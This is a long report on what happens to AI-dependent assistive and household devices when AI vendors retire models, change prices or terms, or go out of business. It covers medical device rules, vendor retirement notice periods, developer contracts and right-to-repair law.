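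Glidance first expected to ship Glide in September 2025. The first units came off the production line around June 2026, according to the forum thread *It looks like Glide really is going to launch* (Charli-Jo, 2026). One buyer in the thread explained that he had ordered early to get a permanently reduced subscription rate. Doerr concluded from Second Sight that a promise of this kind, such as lifetime support, lasts only as long as the company does.

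The most important unknown about Glide is whether it still steers when its connection drops or its subscription lapses. The Lighthouse for the Blind says Glide avoids obstacles using built-in sensors and AI, but the AI could run elsewhere even if the sensors are in the device. Either way, a careful user will keep a cane at hand. The Lighthouse describes Glide as a complement to canes and guide dogs, and a commenter in Charli-Jo's thread mentions a clip that holds a telescopic cane on the device. Users also need the cane on stairs, because they have to carry Glide up them.

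Envision, a Dutch company, launched AI glasses for blind people in 2020. Its app, which has reached nearly a million people, reads signs and menus through the phone's camera (Combs, 2026, *Envision to end operations and stop product development*). In October 2026, Envision announced that it would stop developing its products on December 31 unless it found a partner, and that the online features would start to wind down after that.

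In Envision's *All we had, as far as we could* (2026), a founder explains that glasses were a one-time sale with no recurring revenue, which was also Wink's problem. Selling software instead did not solve the problem. Envision estimates that it and its competitors can reach at most about a million users, and that only a small share of them will pay.

Envision's plan for closing is better than most in the earlier cases. The company promises clear notice before anything stops, though it has not yet set a date. It will cancel subscriptions before it shuts off the online features, so nobody pays for a service that no longer works. It will also release a final free version that runs as many features as possible on the user's own device. A phone can read printed text without a connection, but detailed descriptions of a scene usually come from larger models in data centers, so they will probably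 be the hardest feature to keep.

A large company with a mass-market product is less likely to run out of money, but its blind users are a small part of its business. In July 2026 Meta moved to put accessibility features of its glasses behind a paywall, then "paused" the plan after widespread condemnation, according to Lovejoy (2026), in *An accessibility paywall on Meta Glasses could be good news*. Meta had announced the donation to blind veterans a month earlier. As in Straight's case, publicity protected the users, but the pause does not commit Meta to dropping the plan.

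### When is an aid a medical device?

Special rules on supply apply only if the aid is legally a medical device. In the EU and the United States, that depends mainly on the purpose the maker sells it for. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers instruments and software intended to compensate for an injury or disability. American law covers products intended to treat or mitigate a disease or other condition, or to affect a function of the body.

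The same camera and model can therefore be part of a medical device in one case and an ordinary consumer product in another. An exoskeleton for paralyzed people is a medical device. Glasses that Meta sells to the general public for photos, music and questions are normally a consumer product, even when the wearer is blind.

The hypothetical walking stick, which describes obstacles to its blind owner, is probably a medical device in the EU. In the United States, it almost exactly fits the FDA's category of "electronic vision aid", a device that turns images of objects into sound or touch for people with impaired sight. The FDA puts these aids in the lowest of its three risk classes, so the maker does not need clearance before selling the stick. If the maker advertised it to hikers as a gadget that describes the view, it probably would not be a medical device.

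Medical status adds duties for the maker, such as monitoring safety and reporting serious incidents, and leaves the buyer's ordinary consumer rights in place. It does not directly require the maker to run a service for any number of years. The EU's medical device regulation comes closest, requiring that a device's performance not decline enough to endanger the user within the lifetime the manufacturer states. A regulator could argue that a remote model must therefore keep running for the device's stated lifetime. But the rule refers to the stresses of normal use, which differ from a vendor's decision to retire a model.

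### Warnings before supply ends

Article 10a of the EU Medical Device Regulation and section 506J of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act both require some manufacturers to give warning when supply is about to stop.

| | Article 10a (EU) | Section 506J (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies since | January 10, 2025 | March 2020 |
| Devices | All except custom-made ones | Those critical in a public health emergency, such as life-supporting devices |
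| Trigger | Expected interruption or end of supply that could foreseeably cause serious harm | End or interruption of manufacture likely to disrupt supply, during or ahead of such an emergency |
| Who gets the warning | National authority, plus the distributors, health institutions and professionals the maker supplies directly | FDA |
| Notice | Six months, except in exceptional circumstances | Six months, or as soon as practicable |
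| Duty to keep supplying | None | None |

The American rule does little for the owner of a walking stick or an exoskeleton, because neither is a device that people need to stay alive in an epidemic. Article 10a covers far more products and, according to Mondaq, also binds manufacturers based outside the EU. Its main hurdle is the harm test, for which Luxembourg's Ministry of Health and Social Security gives an imminent risk of death or a serious deterioration in health as examples. The ministry also tells manufacturers to consider whether adequate alternatives exist. A manufacturer could argue that a blind person can go back to a white cane, and Lifeward could argue that personal exoskeletons are not meant to replace a wheelchair, as the Christopher & Dana Reeve Foundation explains.

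It is not settled whether Article 10a covers remote software services. Its text does not mention them, and the law firm Taylor Wessing finds the provision vague enough to leave serious doubt about when it applies. The European Commission revised its guidance in April 2026 to make assessments more consistent, according to *Revision of Q&A on Supply Interruption/Discontinuation Under Article 10a MDR/IVDR* (Van Garsse, 2026).

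The argument for coverage starts from the fact that software can itself be a medical device. If the stick's maker runs a program whose stated purpose is to warn blind people of obstacles, shutting it down looks like ending the supply of a device. Losing the software also puts the user in the same danger as losing the hardware.

The argument against coverage is that "supply" ordinarily means delivering products. If the maker stops selling sticks in January and closes the server in June, the January decision clearly ends supply. Closing the server doesn't reduce deliveries any further, although that is when existing owners lose the function. The list of recipients also suggests that lawmakers had hospital shortages in mind. Under the current wording, the narrower reading seems more likely for a server that supports sticks already sold, and the broader one for medical software that the maker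 supplies as a separate product.

Even on the broader reading, Article 10a would not entitle a blind person who bought the stick from the maker's website to a warning, because that person is neither a health institution nor a professional. Second Sight would likewise have had to alert the authorities and the hospitals it supplied, but its patients would have depended on someone passing the warning on.

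### Wheelchair repair laws and software

American states have gone further on repair. Colorado passed the first repair law for powered wheelchairs in 2022. Since January 1, 2023, it has required manufacturers to provide owners and independent repairers with parts, tools, manuals, embedded software and firmware, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Right To Repair Powered Wheelchairs* (2022). Access to software matters because KFF Health News reported that some chairs require a passcode for any repair. California's law, in force since January 1, 2025, also covers the means to reset a chair's security lock, according to Compliance & Risks' *State by State Comparison Right to Repair Legislation Across the US* (2026).

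Counts of these laws differ. Mother Jones' *Wheelchair Users Are Finally Winning the Right to Repair* (2025) lists California, Colorado, Maryland, Nevada, Oregon and Washington. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) lists four of those states under mobility devices and the other two, California and Oregon, under consumer electronics.

Whether a law helps depends as much on the type of device as on the state. Colorado's 2022 law covers powered wheelchairs, so it might not have helped Straight with his exoskeleton. A Washington House bill, *HB 1826*, used the broader term "mobility devices" for people with physical disabilities. A law with that wording could have given him the name of the missing part and the right to buy it. But WTLV broadcasts in Florida, which is on neither list.

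The owner of the walking stick would first have to show that a repair law covers aids for blind people. If it did, the owner could get a new camera or reload the software stored in the stick. But the model that recognizes obstacles is stored elsewhere, and the stick's maker has no copy to hand over.

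## What do AI vendors promise about price, capacity and the life of a model?

The maker of the walking stick therefore depends on the AI vendor's promises, which appear in two kinds of document that the vendor writes and can change. A retirement policy, usually a page of the technical documentation, covers how long a model stays available and how much warning customers get. The developer terms are the contract, and they cover price, suspension and damages.

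### Retirement policies

Vendors distinguish generally available models, which are meant for finished products, from previews, which are trial versions. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for image generators and specialized variants, such as those adapted for programming. It may withdraw a preview with about two weeks' notice. It may give less notice in any of these cases if there are safety or compliance concerns.

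Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations* to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring any publicly released version of Claude, its family of models. It also lists a date for each current model, usually a year after release, and does not expect to retire the model before then.

Microsoft sells models from OpenAI and other companies through its cloud service, Azure, and sets its own schedule for retiring them. It fixes a generally available model's retirement date at launch, normally 18 months ahead, and grants no extensions. After 12 months, only existing customers can use the model.

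| Vendor | Notice, general models | Notice, previews | Stated period of availability | Requests after the date | Automatic replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialized and image models | As little as 2 weeks | None | Refused | No |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No separate figure | About a year, marked as tentative | Fail with an error | No |
| Microsoft Azure | 60 days | 30 days | 18 months, or 12 for some models | Fail with an error, unless upgraded | Yes for standard service, no for reserved capacity |
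| Google | 29 and 14 days in two recent cases | Same day in one recent case | Earliest retirement date for some models | Gemini API: a newer model answers. Google Cloud: usually an error | Yes in recent cases on the Gemini API, at the newer model's price |

If a request to a retired model returns an error, the maker's server gets no temperature setting to pass on, and the thermostat has to run without one. If the vendor automatically switches to a replacement, the server still gets answers, but from a model that the maker may never have tested. Azure's standard customers can choose to upgrade when a new default model appears, only at retirement, or never, in which case their service stops on the retirement date.

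Google's redirection does not guarantee that a device keeps working either. On December 1, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Google's announcements, lists "breaking API changes" in the newer model, including stricter checks on function calling. Models use function calling to issue commands such as "set the living room to 21 degrees". Because of these changes, requests from a maker that ignored the notice could still fail.

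Makers can avoid most short retirement notices by not building on preview models, but they do not always have a stable alternative. In March 2026, Google listed June 17 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. A developer using both in a live product asked in the forum thread *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models* what would replace them, because the available successors were still previews. By May, Google had released a stable Gemini 3.5 Flash and postponed the retirement of 2.5 Pro to October 16 at the earliest. Google eventually kept 2.5 Pro available until December.

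### What notice did customers get?

The vendors publish enough dates to check. The last column counts from the date in the model's name or, for Google's models, from release.

| Model | Announced | End of service | Notice | Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 183 days | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 92 days | 21 months |
| GPT-4o mini | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 92 days | 30 months |
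| Claude Opus 3 | June 30, 2025 | January 5, 2026 | 189 days | 22 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (first version) | August 13, 2025 | October 28, 2025 | 76 days | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | 60 days | 15 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2, 2026 | December 1, 2026 | 29 days | 17 months |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 1, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | 14 days | 2 months |

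OpenAI gave GPT-5 users exactly the six months' notice it had promised, but it gave only three months for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions. A developer complained in October 2026 that this shutdown came without the required notice, and OpenAI's own dates show that the complaint is right. The four models are neither previews nor specialized variants like those OpenAI gives as examples. OpenAI could have relied on its exception for safety or compliance, but its list of retirements mentions no such reason.

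The end date also depends on who sells the model. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to end GPT-4.1 on Azure on October 14, three months before OpenAI. But customers that have adapted GPT-4.1 to their own products can keep running those versions on Azure until October 2027, while OpenAI shuts down adapted versions at the same time as the original.

Google's customers had known for months that Gemini 2.5 Pro would be retired, so the 29-day figure makes the change look more sudden than it was. In the most extreme case, Google released Gemini 4 Argon for general use on October 13 and will redirect its requests to Gemini 4 Carbon nine weeks later. The two models have the same price per token and accept requests in the same form, so most products should keep working after the switch. But Google warns that Carbon can use more tokens to reason about complex tasks, which makes it slower and raises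 the bill.

The retirement lists can contain mistakes. In April 2026 OpenAI emailed developers a list of 29 models that it would shut down within three to six months. According to the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, the email wrongly included one model that OpenAI meant to keep and another that it had already shut down in March. One speech model later disappeared from the published list, and a developer began to hope that the model would stay available, but it was then listed again.

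Choosing a model by a general name does not protect against its retirement. OpenAI offers many models under both a dated name, which always refers to the same version, and an undated name, which refers to a version OpenAI chooses. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether the undated name "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after the dated version closed. OpenAI's November list gives the same retirement date for both.

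Users of a vendor's own chat app can get even less warning. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It had removed the model once before and brought it back after paying users complained. API customers kept GPT-4o for the time being.

### How Anthropic shortened its notice period

Anthropic once promised three times as much notice before retiring a model as it does now. In an earlier version of its *Model Deprecations* page, it promised at least six months' notice and a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least one year after launch. The oldest models, which few customers still used, were already an exception and got 60 days' notice. That version mentions a notice of September 4, 2024 but not the model Anthropic released on October 22, so it dates from the weeks between.

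By late October 2025, Anthropic promised everyone only 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and it gave a "Tentative Retirement Date" instead of a guaranteed one. The change seems to have come in the summer of 2025, because Anthropic gave 189 days' notice for Claude Opus 3 in June and 76 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 in August.

A maker that built a product on Claude Sonnet 3.5 in September 2024 could have read both of Anthropic's older promises, which were to keep the model running until at least June 2025 and to give six months' notice before retiring it. Anthropic kept the model running until October 2025 but did not give six months' notice. It has since kept its promise of shorter notice, giving between 60 and 114 days in its eight announcements from August 2025 to November 2026.

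OpenAI has changed its policy too. In August 2026, the shorter notice period in OpenAI's *Deprecations* still applied only to specialized variants. By November OpenAI had added image generators, and it gave users of one of them 92 days' notice, compared with 182 days for its predecessors. A maker that promises its customers ten years of service is therefore relying on a policy that the vendor can change several times during those years, much as owners of Neato robots relied on Vorwerk's announcement of five years of service.

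### Why preserved weights do not keep a device running

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and a vendor that deletes them cannot bring the model back. Anthropic has committed to preserve its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again. It acknowledges that retiring a model forces users to switch to another, deprives researchers who are studying it, and may raise concerns about the model's welfare.

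This commitment does not keep the thermostat working. Stored weights are only files, and to answer a request, someone has to load them onto powerful processors and keep those running. Anthropic retires models to free that capacity for new ones, so the thermostat's request gets the same error whether or not Anthropic has kept the files. The maker gets no copy of the weights and no right to have Anthropic run them again.

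In some cases, OpenAI lets developers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, which is closer to what a device needs. OpenAI publishes no price or duration for this option and refers developers to its sales team. The option seems more realistic for a company with millions of devices than for a small maker.

### What the contracts allow

The table compares the standard terms for developers. The Anthropic entries come from its *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026, and the OpenAI entries come from the agreement it published in May 2025. OpenAI replaced that agreement with one that took effect on January 1, 2026. The new version, archived by ConductAtlas (2026), keeps the right to leave after a reduction in service and the limits on damages.

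| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Price increase | Takes effect 30 days after posting, or sooner if the customer gets direct notice | Takes effect 14 days after posting |
| Reduced service | No specific clause | Customer has five business days to decide to leave, then gives 30 days' notice |
| Termination by the vendor | For any reason, with 30 days' notice | For a breach the customer does not fix in 30 days, or if the customer closes or becomes insolvent |
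| Suspension | For misuse by the customer or any user, attacks, legal reasons, or a material increase in cost | For a breach, a legal requirement or a security emergency, without warning if necessary |
| Uptime | None promised | None promised, but the service must match its documentation |
| Maximum damages | Fees of the previous 12 months | Fees of the previous 12 months, with exceptions such as gross negligence |

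Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but it can end the whole contract with 30 days' notice. A maker could therefore lose its account before any of the models it uses is retired. Anthropic can also suspend an account because of what one user does. If the owner of one thermostat misused the model behind it, Anthropic could cut off every thermostat of that brand, though it would have little commercial reason to. It accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension.

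Under the insolvency clause in its 2025 agreement, OpenAI could end its contract with a device maker that becomes insolvent, even if someone were still paying the bill. This matters in cases like Moxie's, because the device maker's customers might hope that an administrator will keep the service running while looking for a buyer.

The limits on damages leave a maker with almost nothing to pass on to owners. A maker with 10,000 thermostats that use GPT-6 Luna, at the $2.74 a year each worked out earlier, would pay OpenAI about $27,400 a year. That is normally the most it could recover, or $2.74 for each thermostat it sold for $250. It could recover even that amount only for losses that the contract covers. Both contracts exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, and Anthropic's also excludes the cost of finding a substitute.

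A maker that gets too little notice of a model's retirement might be able to bring a claim under one clause of OpenAI's 2025 agreement, which warrants that the service will conform to its documentation in all material respects. OpenAI publishes its retirement policy among its technical documents, so the maker could argue that giving 92 days' notice instead of six months broke the warranty. OpenAI could answer that the warranty concerns how the service works while it is running, which seems the more natural reading. The agreement would also require the maker to bring its claim in arbitration rather than in court.

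These are standard terms, and Anthropic's allow the parties to agree on other prices. A company of Apple's size negotiates its own contract, but a household with a direct arrangement accepts the standard terms, which Anthropic says are "not for consumer use". Whether they could be enforced against a consumer depends on the country's law.

### Price increases and tighter limits in practice

Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on November 10, 2026 at an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. It doubled both rates when the offer ended on November 30, which would also double the yearly cost for the thermostat priced earlier. Google had announced the end date at launch, so an attentive maker would have planned for it.

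A maker that was still using Gemini 2.5 Pro has less control over its costs. Google moved the maker's requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash on December 1, and the price of that model will double after December 31, according to AI Toolbox (2026). The thermostat's requests would cost about $21 a year at December's rates and $41 from January.

Vendors can also tighten usage limits. In March 2026 Google announced caps on how much each billing account may spend on the Gemini API, starting at $250 for the lowest paid tier, with enforcement from April 1. OpenAI forbids customers to bypass its limits, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reserves a minimum capacity for customers under its standard terms. A maker whose thermostat sells better than expected could reach a limit in the middle of winter.

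However, the price of a given level of ability has fallen by much more than these increases. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o. The thermostat would have cost $65.70 a year with GPT-4o at its late 2024 price. With Luna it costs $2.74, which is 96% less. OpenAI's recommendation does not prove that Luna is as good as GPT-4o at every task, but interpreting a remark about a cold room is an easy task.

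Makers get this saving only if they change models. Over ten years, the work of moving from one model to the next is probably a bigger risk for the thermostat's maker than the price of tokens.

### How many model changes in ten years?

Since July 2025, Anthropic has retired eleven Claude models with a date in their names. They lasted between 12 and 25 months, with a median of 14. If each model lasts 14 months, a device maker that adopts each one on the day of its release and keeps it until retirement has to change models eight times in ten years. A careful maker that tests each model first and starts using it three months after release gets only 11 months out of it and has to change ten times.

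| Life of each model | Example | Changes, adopting at release | Changes, adopting three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Claude Opus 4.1 | 9 | 13 |
| 14 months | Median of eleven Claude models | 8 | 10 |
| 16 months | GPT-5 nano | 7 | 9 |
| 18 months | Azure's standard period | 6 | 7 |
| 30 months | GPT-4o mini | 3 | 4 |

The history of Claude models fits the middle of the table. A maker that launched a thermostat with Claude Sonnet 3.5 in September 2024 had to replace the model in October 2025. If it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic recommended at the time, it had to replace the model again by November 30, 2026, a little over two years after launch.

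The cheapest models, which suit a thermostat best, seem to have shorter and shorter lives. GPT-4o mini will have lasted 30 months, GPT-4.1 nano lasted 18, GPT-5 nano will reach 16 and GPT-5.4 nano just over 12. Part of this trend arises because the list includes only models with end dates. A 2026 model that already has one must be short-lived, and longer-lived models from that year are not yet listed. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, has the same date in its name as GPT-5.4 nano but had no end date in November.

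A model that a vendor recommends as a replacement can itself be shut down soon afterward. OpenAI suggested GPT-5.4 nano as the new basis for adapted versions of GPT-4.1 nano, which it shut down on October 23, 2026. Three weeks before that shutdown, it announced that GPT-5.4 nano would close on April 1, 2027. A maker that switched to GPT-5.4 nano on the last day would get 160 days of use. Recommendations can also change during the notice period. In August, OpenAI was directing GPT-5 users to GPT-5.6 Sol, but by November it was directing them to GPT-6.1 Sol.

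For each change, the thermostat's maker has to check at least the following:

- **Requests.** The new model may reject settings that the old one accepted. Anthropic has removed a setting called "temperature", which has nothing to do with heating and controls how much the answers vary. A maker that used it to get consistent answers now gets an error.
- **Commands.** The answer must still have the format that the thermostat's software expects, with a temperature inside the permitted range.
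- **Interpretation.** The maker needs a collection of real remarks, in every language it supports, to see whether "it's a bit stuffy in here" still leads to a sensible setting.
- **Cost and speed.** A model that reasons for longer produces more output tokens and may answer after the thermostat has stopped waiting.
- **Failure.** The thermostat must still do something safe when the answer is late, wrong or missing.

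Some faults produce no error message. In the forum post *Gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-12-15 still truncates final sentences; 2025-03-20 is being deprecated*, a developer reported that OpenAI's newer speech model often cut off the end of the last sentence. The request succeeded, and a second attempt with the same text sometimes produced complete audio. A walking stick with this fault could say "clear path" when it should say "clear path, then steps down". According to baeke.info (2026), Microsoft advises also trying the new model on a small share of live requests, because tests beforehand can miss such problems.

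Speech models have their own retirement dates. On February 26, 2027, OpenAI will shut down several models that turn speech into text. A voice-controlled thermostat may therefore need more changes than the table shows. If the maker's server assembles the prompts and chooses the model, the maker can make each change there without updating the thermostats. If the model's name is stored in the thermostat, every unit needs a software update, including any offline when the update goes out.

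The work costs about the same for a small maker as for a large one. If each change takes one engineer a month, at $15,000, eight changes in ten years cost $120,000. For a maker that sold 10,000 thermostats, that is $12 each, less than half the cost of ten years of Luna. A start-up that sold 500 would have to spend $240 on each, almost the full price of the device, long after the owners had paid for it.

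## Does right-to-repair law reach a part that sits on a remote server?

Right-to-repair laws require manufacturers to supply parts, tools and manuals, and sometimes software, to owners and independent repairers on fair terms. These laws help the owner of a phone with a dead battery. Whether they also help the owner of a thermostat that has lost its AI model depends on what counts as a part, a tool and a repair.

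No repair law discussed here is known to require anyone to supply a server, an API key or an AI model. New York's and Minnesota's statutes and the EU's directive contain no such duty, and Faegre Drinker mentions none in its survey of the other American states. An owner would have to argue that a law's general wording covers a remote service.

### What the American state laws require

One example of "fair terms" is New York's law, under which manufacturers must provide manuals and tools free, apart from printing or shipping costs, and sell parts at reasonable cost (New York State Senate, *Sale of digital electronic equipment; diagnostic and repair information*, 2023). The Minnesota Legislature's *Digital Fair Repair* entitles independent repairers to the lowest price that any authorized repairer pays for a tool or for software.

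New York and Minnesota differ most on household devices. New York's law excludes home appliances that contain digital electronics and lists heating units and security devices among its examples, "including any related software and components". A smart lock is very likely a security device, and a thermostat probably falls under the exclusion too. Minnesota's law has no such exclusion, and Consumer Reports counts smart appliances among the products that law covers.

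Even in Minnesota, the law applies only if the manufacturer makes parts, tools or manuals available to authorized repairers. A manufacturer that repairs its own products usually counts as an authorized repairer, but a company that never repairs its thermostats could argue that it has no duty under the law. A company that gives the customer an equivalent new device for free is exempt.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Products | Notable rule |
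|---|---|---|---|
| New York | In force for equipment made since July 2023 | Digital electronics, but not most smart appliances | Fines of up to $500 per violation |
| Minnesota | In force for equipment sold since July 2021 | Most products with digital electronics | Fines of up to $25,000 per violation |
| California | In force | Consumer electronics | Supply for three years after last manufacture at $50 to $99.99, and seven years above that |
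| Oregon | In force since January 2025 | Consumer electronics | Fines start in July 2027 |
| Colorado | In force since January 2026 | Digital electronics, possibly including app-connected appliances | Owners can sue for damages |
| Washington | In force since January 2026 | Electronics and appliances | Only the attorney general can enforce it |
| Connecticut | In force since July 2026 | Electronics such as televisions, and major appliances | Supply for three or five years, depending on price |
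| Texas | In force since September 2026 | Digital electronics, with many exclusions | Manufacturer may refund or replace instead |
| Kansas | Starts in July 2027 | Digital electronics with a wholesale price above $50 | Manufacturer may refund or replace instead |

The start dates for Oregon, Colorado and Washington come from *Right-to-Repair Laws Now Active in More States; Federal Bill Introduced* (Solano, 2026), and most of the other entries draw on Faegre Drinker's survey. If California's law covers the $250 thermostat, its maker must supply parts for seven years after making the last thermostat. That is much longer than the 14 months a typical Claude model lasted, but the requirement applies to parts such as displays and circuit boards.

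Some states also ban parts pairing, the use of software to make a device reject a replacement part that the manufacturer has not approved. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Right to Repair Landscape in 2026* (2026) lists Colorado and Oregon, and Faegre Drinker adds Washington. Such a ban could help someone whose lock rejects a new keypad. It would not prevent the maker from switching off voice control when a subscription ends, because that involves no replacement part.

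In June 2026, New York's legislature passed the Electronics Repair Scores Act, which would require manufacturers to rate digital products from 1 to 10 for ease of repair, using criteria set by the state government, and print the score on the packaging. According to Lane (2026), in *NY sends repairability labeling bill to governor*, Governor Kathy Hochul had not indicated whether she would sign it. Unless the criteria take remote services into account, a thermostat with an easily replaced screen could score highly and still lose its main selling point when the AI model it depends on is retired.

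### The EU's list of products

The European Union's *Directive on common rules promoting the repair of goods* (2024/1799) requires manufacturers to repair listed products at the owner's request, within a reasonable time and either free of charge or for a reasonable price. This duty covers defects for which the seller is not legally liable, for example because the liability period has ended. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, its representative, importer or distributor must do the repair. The duty does not apply where repair is impossible.

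Member states had to apply the directive from July 31, 2026. Germany's law took effect on July 23, according to Pinsent Masons' *Manufacturers face extra repair requirements as new legislation takes effect* (2026). But Right to Repair Europe's *The Right to Repair Directive* (2026) found that, a day before the deadline, only a handful of countries had told the European Commission that they had fully adopted the rules.

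The duty to repair covers only the products on the directive's list:

- washing machines, washer-dryers, tumble dryers and dishwashers
- refrigerators
- electronic displays
- mobile phones, cordless phones and tablets
- servers and data storage products
- welding equipment
- vacuum cleaners
- products with batteries for light vehicles such as e-bikes
- domestic room heaters

The list omits locks, separately sold thermostats and mobility aids. Its entry for servers covers machines that customers buy, so it does not oblige a thermostat's maker to keep its own server running. The entry for vacuum cleaners has no practical effect yet because, as Right to Repair Europe points out, it refers to an older regulation with no repair requirements. A robot vacuum like Neato's would therefore gain nothing from being on the list.

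Room heaters are the covered products closest to the thermostat. *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2026/74* (2026) added them in January 2026, and *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/1103* (2024) sets the detailed requirements. Manufacturers of electric room heaters must supply the control as a spare part to professional repairers for at least ten years after they put the last unit of a model on the market. For most types of heater, they must also supply the room thermostat. They must make software updates available free for at least ten years.

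A household with an AI thermostat built into an electric heater is better protected than one with the same thermostat on the wall, because the regulation treats a control sold separately as a different product and does not extend the spare-parts duty to it. The new entry in the repair directive does not mention separate controls.

Even the heater's owner has no clear right to the model. The regulation defines a spare part as a separate part that can replace one "in a product", and a model in a data center was never in the heater. A software update also differs from a running service, because the manufacturer can deliver the update and then close its server.

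The heater regulation allows a heater to use up to 3 watts while idle if it needs input from a network to heat a room automatically, and up to 1 watt otherwise. But it does not require anyone to keep providing that input. The Commission must consider by May 2029 whether the regulation should cover "software controls", which suggests that it does not cover them now.

The repair directive also bars manufacturers of listed products from using "contractual clauses, hardware or software techniques that impede the repair of goods" unless they have "legitimate and objective" reasons, which can include protecting intellectual property. This rule might well apply if a heater's software rejected a compatible replacement control. It is much less likely to apply to an update like Futurehome's, which disabled functions until the owner paid, because that update interfered with the use of a working device.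 Futurehome's hub is also not a listed product.

### Is access to a model a part or a tool?

The best case for the owner comes from the definitions in the American statutes. It has five steps:

1. The thermostat is covered equipment, because it depends on digital electronics.
2. Without the model, it is no longer in full working order.
3. Restoring it is a repair. New York defines repair as "any act needed to restore" equipment "to fully working order", and the definition does not require a broken component.
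4. Access to the model is a part or a tool needed for that repair. Both New York and Minnesota define tools to include software and "other mechanisms" that perform any function required to make the equipment fully functional again.
5. The manufacturer must make the necessary parts and tools available to the owner, so it must provide access to the model.

The first step probably fails in New York because of the exclusion for home appliances, but it could succeed in Minnesota. Minnesota's law does not define repair, though its definition of a tool also refers to restoring full function. The second step depends on how the maker sold the device, and is easier to argue for a thermostat advertised as "AI included" than for one that gained a voice assistant in a later update.

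The fourth step is the weakest. Once a repair tool has fixed a device, the device works without it. The thermostat would need the model again at the next request, so the model is more like electricity than a screwdriver. Calling the model a part is also difficult, because both statutes define parts as replacement parts that the manufacturer makes available for repair. If the manufacturer gives nobody an API key as a spare part, it may have nothing to share. Minnesota's definition of embedded software does not help either, since it covers programs delivered with the equipment or with a part for it.

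The price rules make the argument even harder. If model access were a tool, a manufacturer in New York would have to provide it for free, and the statute sets no time limit. A court would probably hesitate to conclude that legislators had created such a large obligation without mentioning it. If model access were a part, the manufacturer could charge a reasonable price, so the owner would still be paying for the service.

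Minnesota's right-to-repair law does not require a manufacturer to supply a part or tool that is "no longer available" to it. When a vendor retires the AI model that a thermostat depends on, the thermostat's maker can no longer get that model for itself or its customers. The right-to-repair statutes apply to companies that sell or lease the equipment, so they do not cover a vendor that sells only access to the model.

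An owner would have a better chance against a maker that closed its own server but still had the software, which the owner could run on a home computer. Minnesota's trade secret protection has an exception for what is needed to provide parts and tools on fair terms, while New York's has none. The maker could reply that the law covers software used to repair thermostats, and that the server software was made to operate them. That reply is probably correct, but no court is known to have ruled on the question.

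The broader objection is that repair law covers faults, not the end of a service. In the EU, this objection is close to decisive, because the directive applies only "in the event of a defect". Its introduction also says that manufacturers should remain free to stop making a product, subject to their duties to supply parts and tools. In the United States, the objection has less support in the text, since New York's definition of repair does not require a defect. It is still the more natural reading of a law about parts, tools and manuals.

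### Breaking a digital lock

Owners who cannot get help from the maker can try to change the device themselves, but software locks often block them. Google's locks on the early Nest thermostats, for example, prevent owners from installing other software or connecting the thermostat to another company's system, as Fight to Repair explains.

In the United States, breaking such a lock can violate copyright law. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998, generally prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the program inside a thermostat. The ban can therefore apply to a thermostat's owner who only wants to control the heating and has no interest in copying the program.

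Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also adopt temporary exemptions to the law on the recommendation of the head of the Copyright Office, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). In 2021 the Librarian adopted an exemption for diagnosing, maintaining and repairing devices "primarily designed for use by consumers", according to IP Update's *US Copyright Office Expands Rights to Repair Software-Enabled Devices*. The Librarian renewed this exemption in 2024, along with the others for which someone had filed a renewal petition.

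A home lock or thermostat fits that description. Medical devices have a separate exemption, which matters for the walking stick because New York's and Minnesota's electronics laws exclude medical devices. That exemption expires in October 2027 unless the Librarian renews it, according to DOTmed, and the one for consumer devices is on the same three-year cycle. An owner who buys a thermostat today and keeps it for ten years would need the Librarian to renew the consumer exemption several times.

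The exemption lets the owner bypass the lock on the device's own software. It gives no right to access the maker's server or use its API key, and it does not require the maker to cooperate. Restoring a schedule that the thermostat had when it was sold looks like repair, but adding a new voice assistant looks more like an upgrade, which the exemption may not cover.

The biggest practical problem is sharing the tools that unlock a device. Section 1201 bans breaking a lock and separately bans supplying other people with the means to break it. The Librarian of Congress can make exceptions only to the first ban. *Advancing Innovation in a Software-Enabled World*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, criticizes the resulting uncertainty about help from third parties. An owner who can write a program to unlock a thermostat may use it for a repair, but a programmer who publishes the same program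 for other owners risks breaking the law. Most owners cannot write such a program, so they depend on someone else taking that risk.

OpenMoxie avoided this problem because the robot's maker sent out an update that let it connect to another server without owners having to break a digital lock.

### Bounties for cut-off devices

The FULU Foundation, a nonprofit that Louis Rossmann helps run, pays people to find ways past such locks. It offers $10,000 to the first person to prove they have a fix for a particular device, and it matches public donations up to another $10,000. Its targets have included refrigerators that accept only the manufacturer's water filters and an Xbox whose disc drive cannot be replaced without Microsoft's approval. Donations raised the Xbox bounty to more than $30,000.

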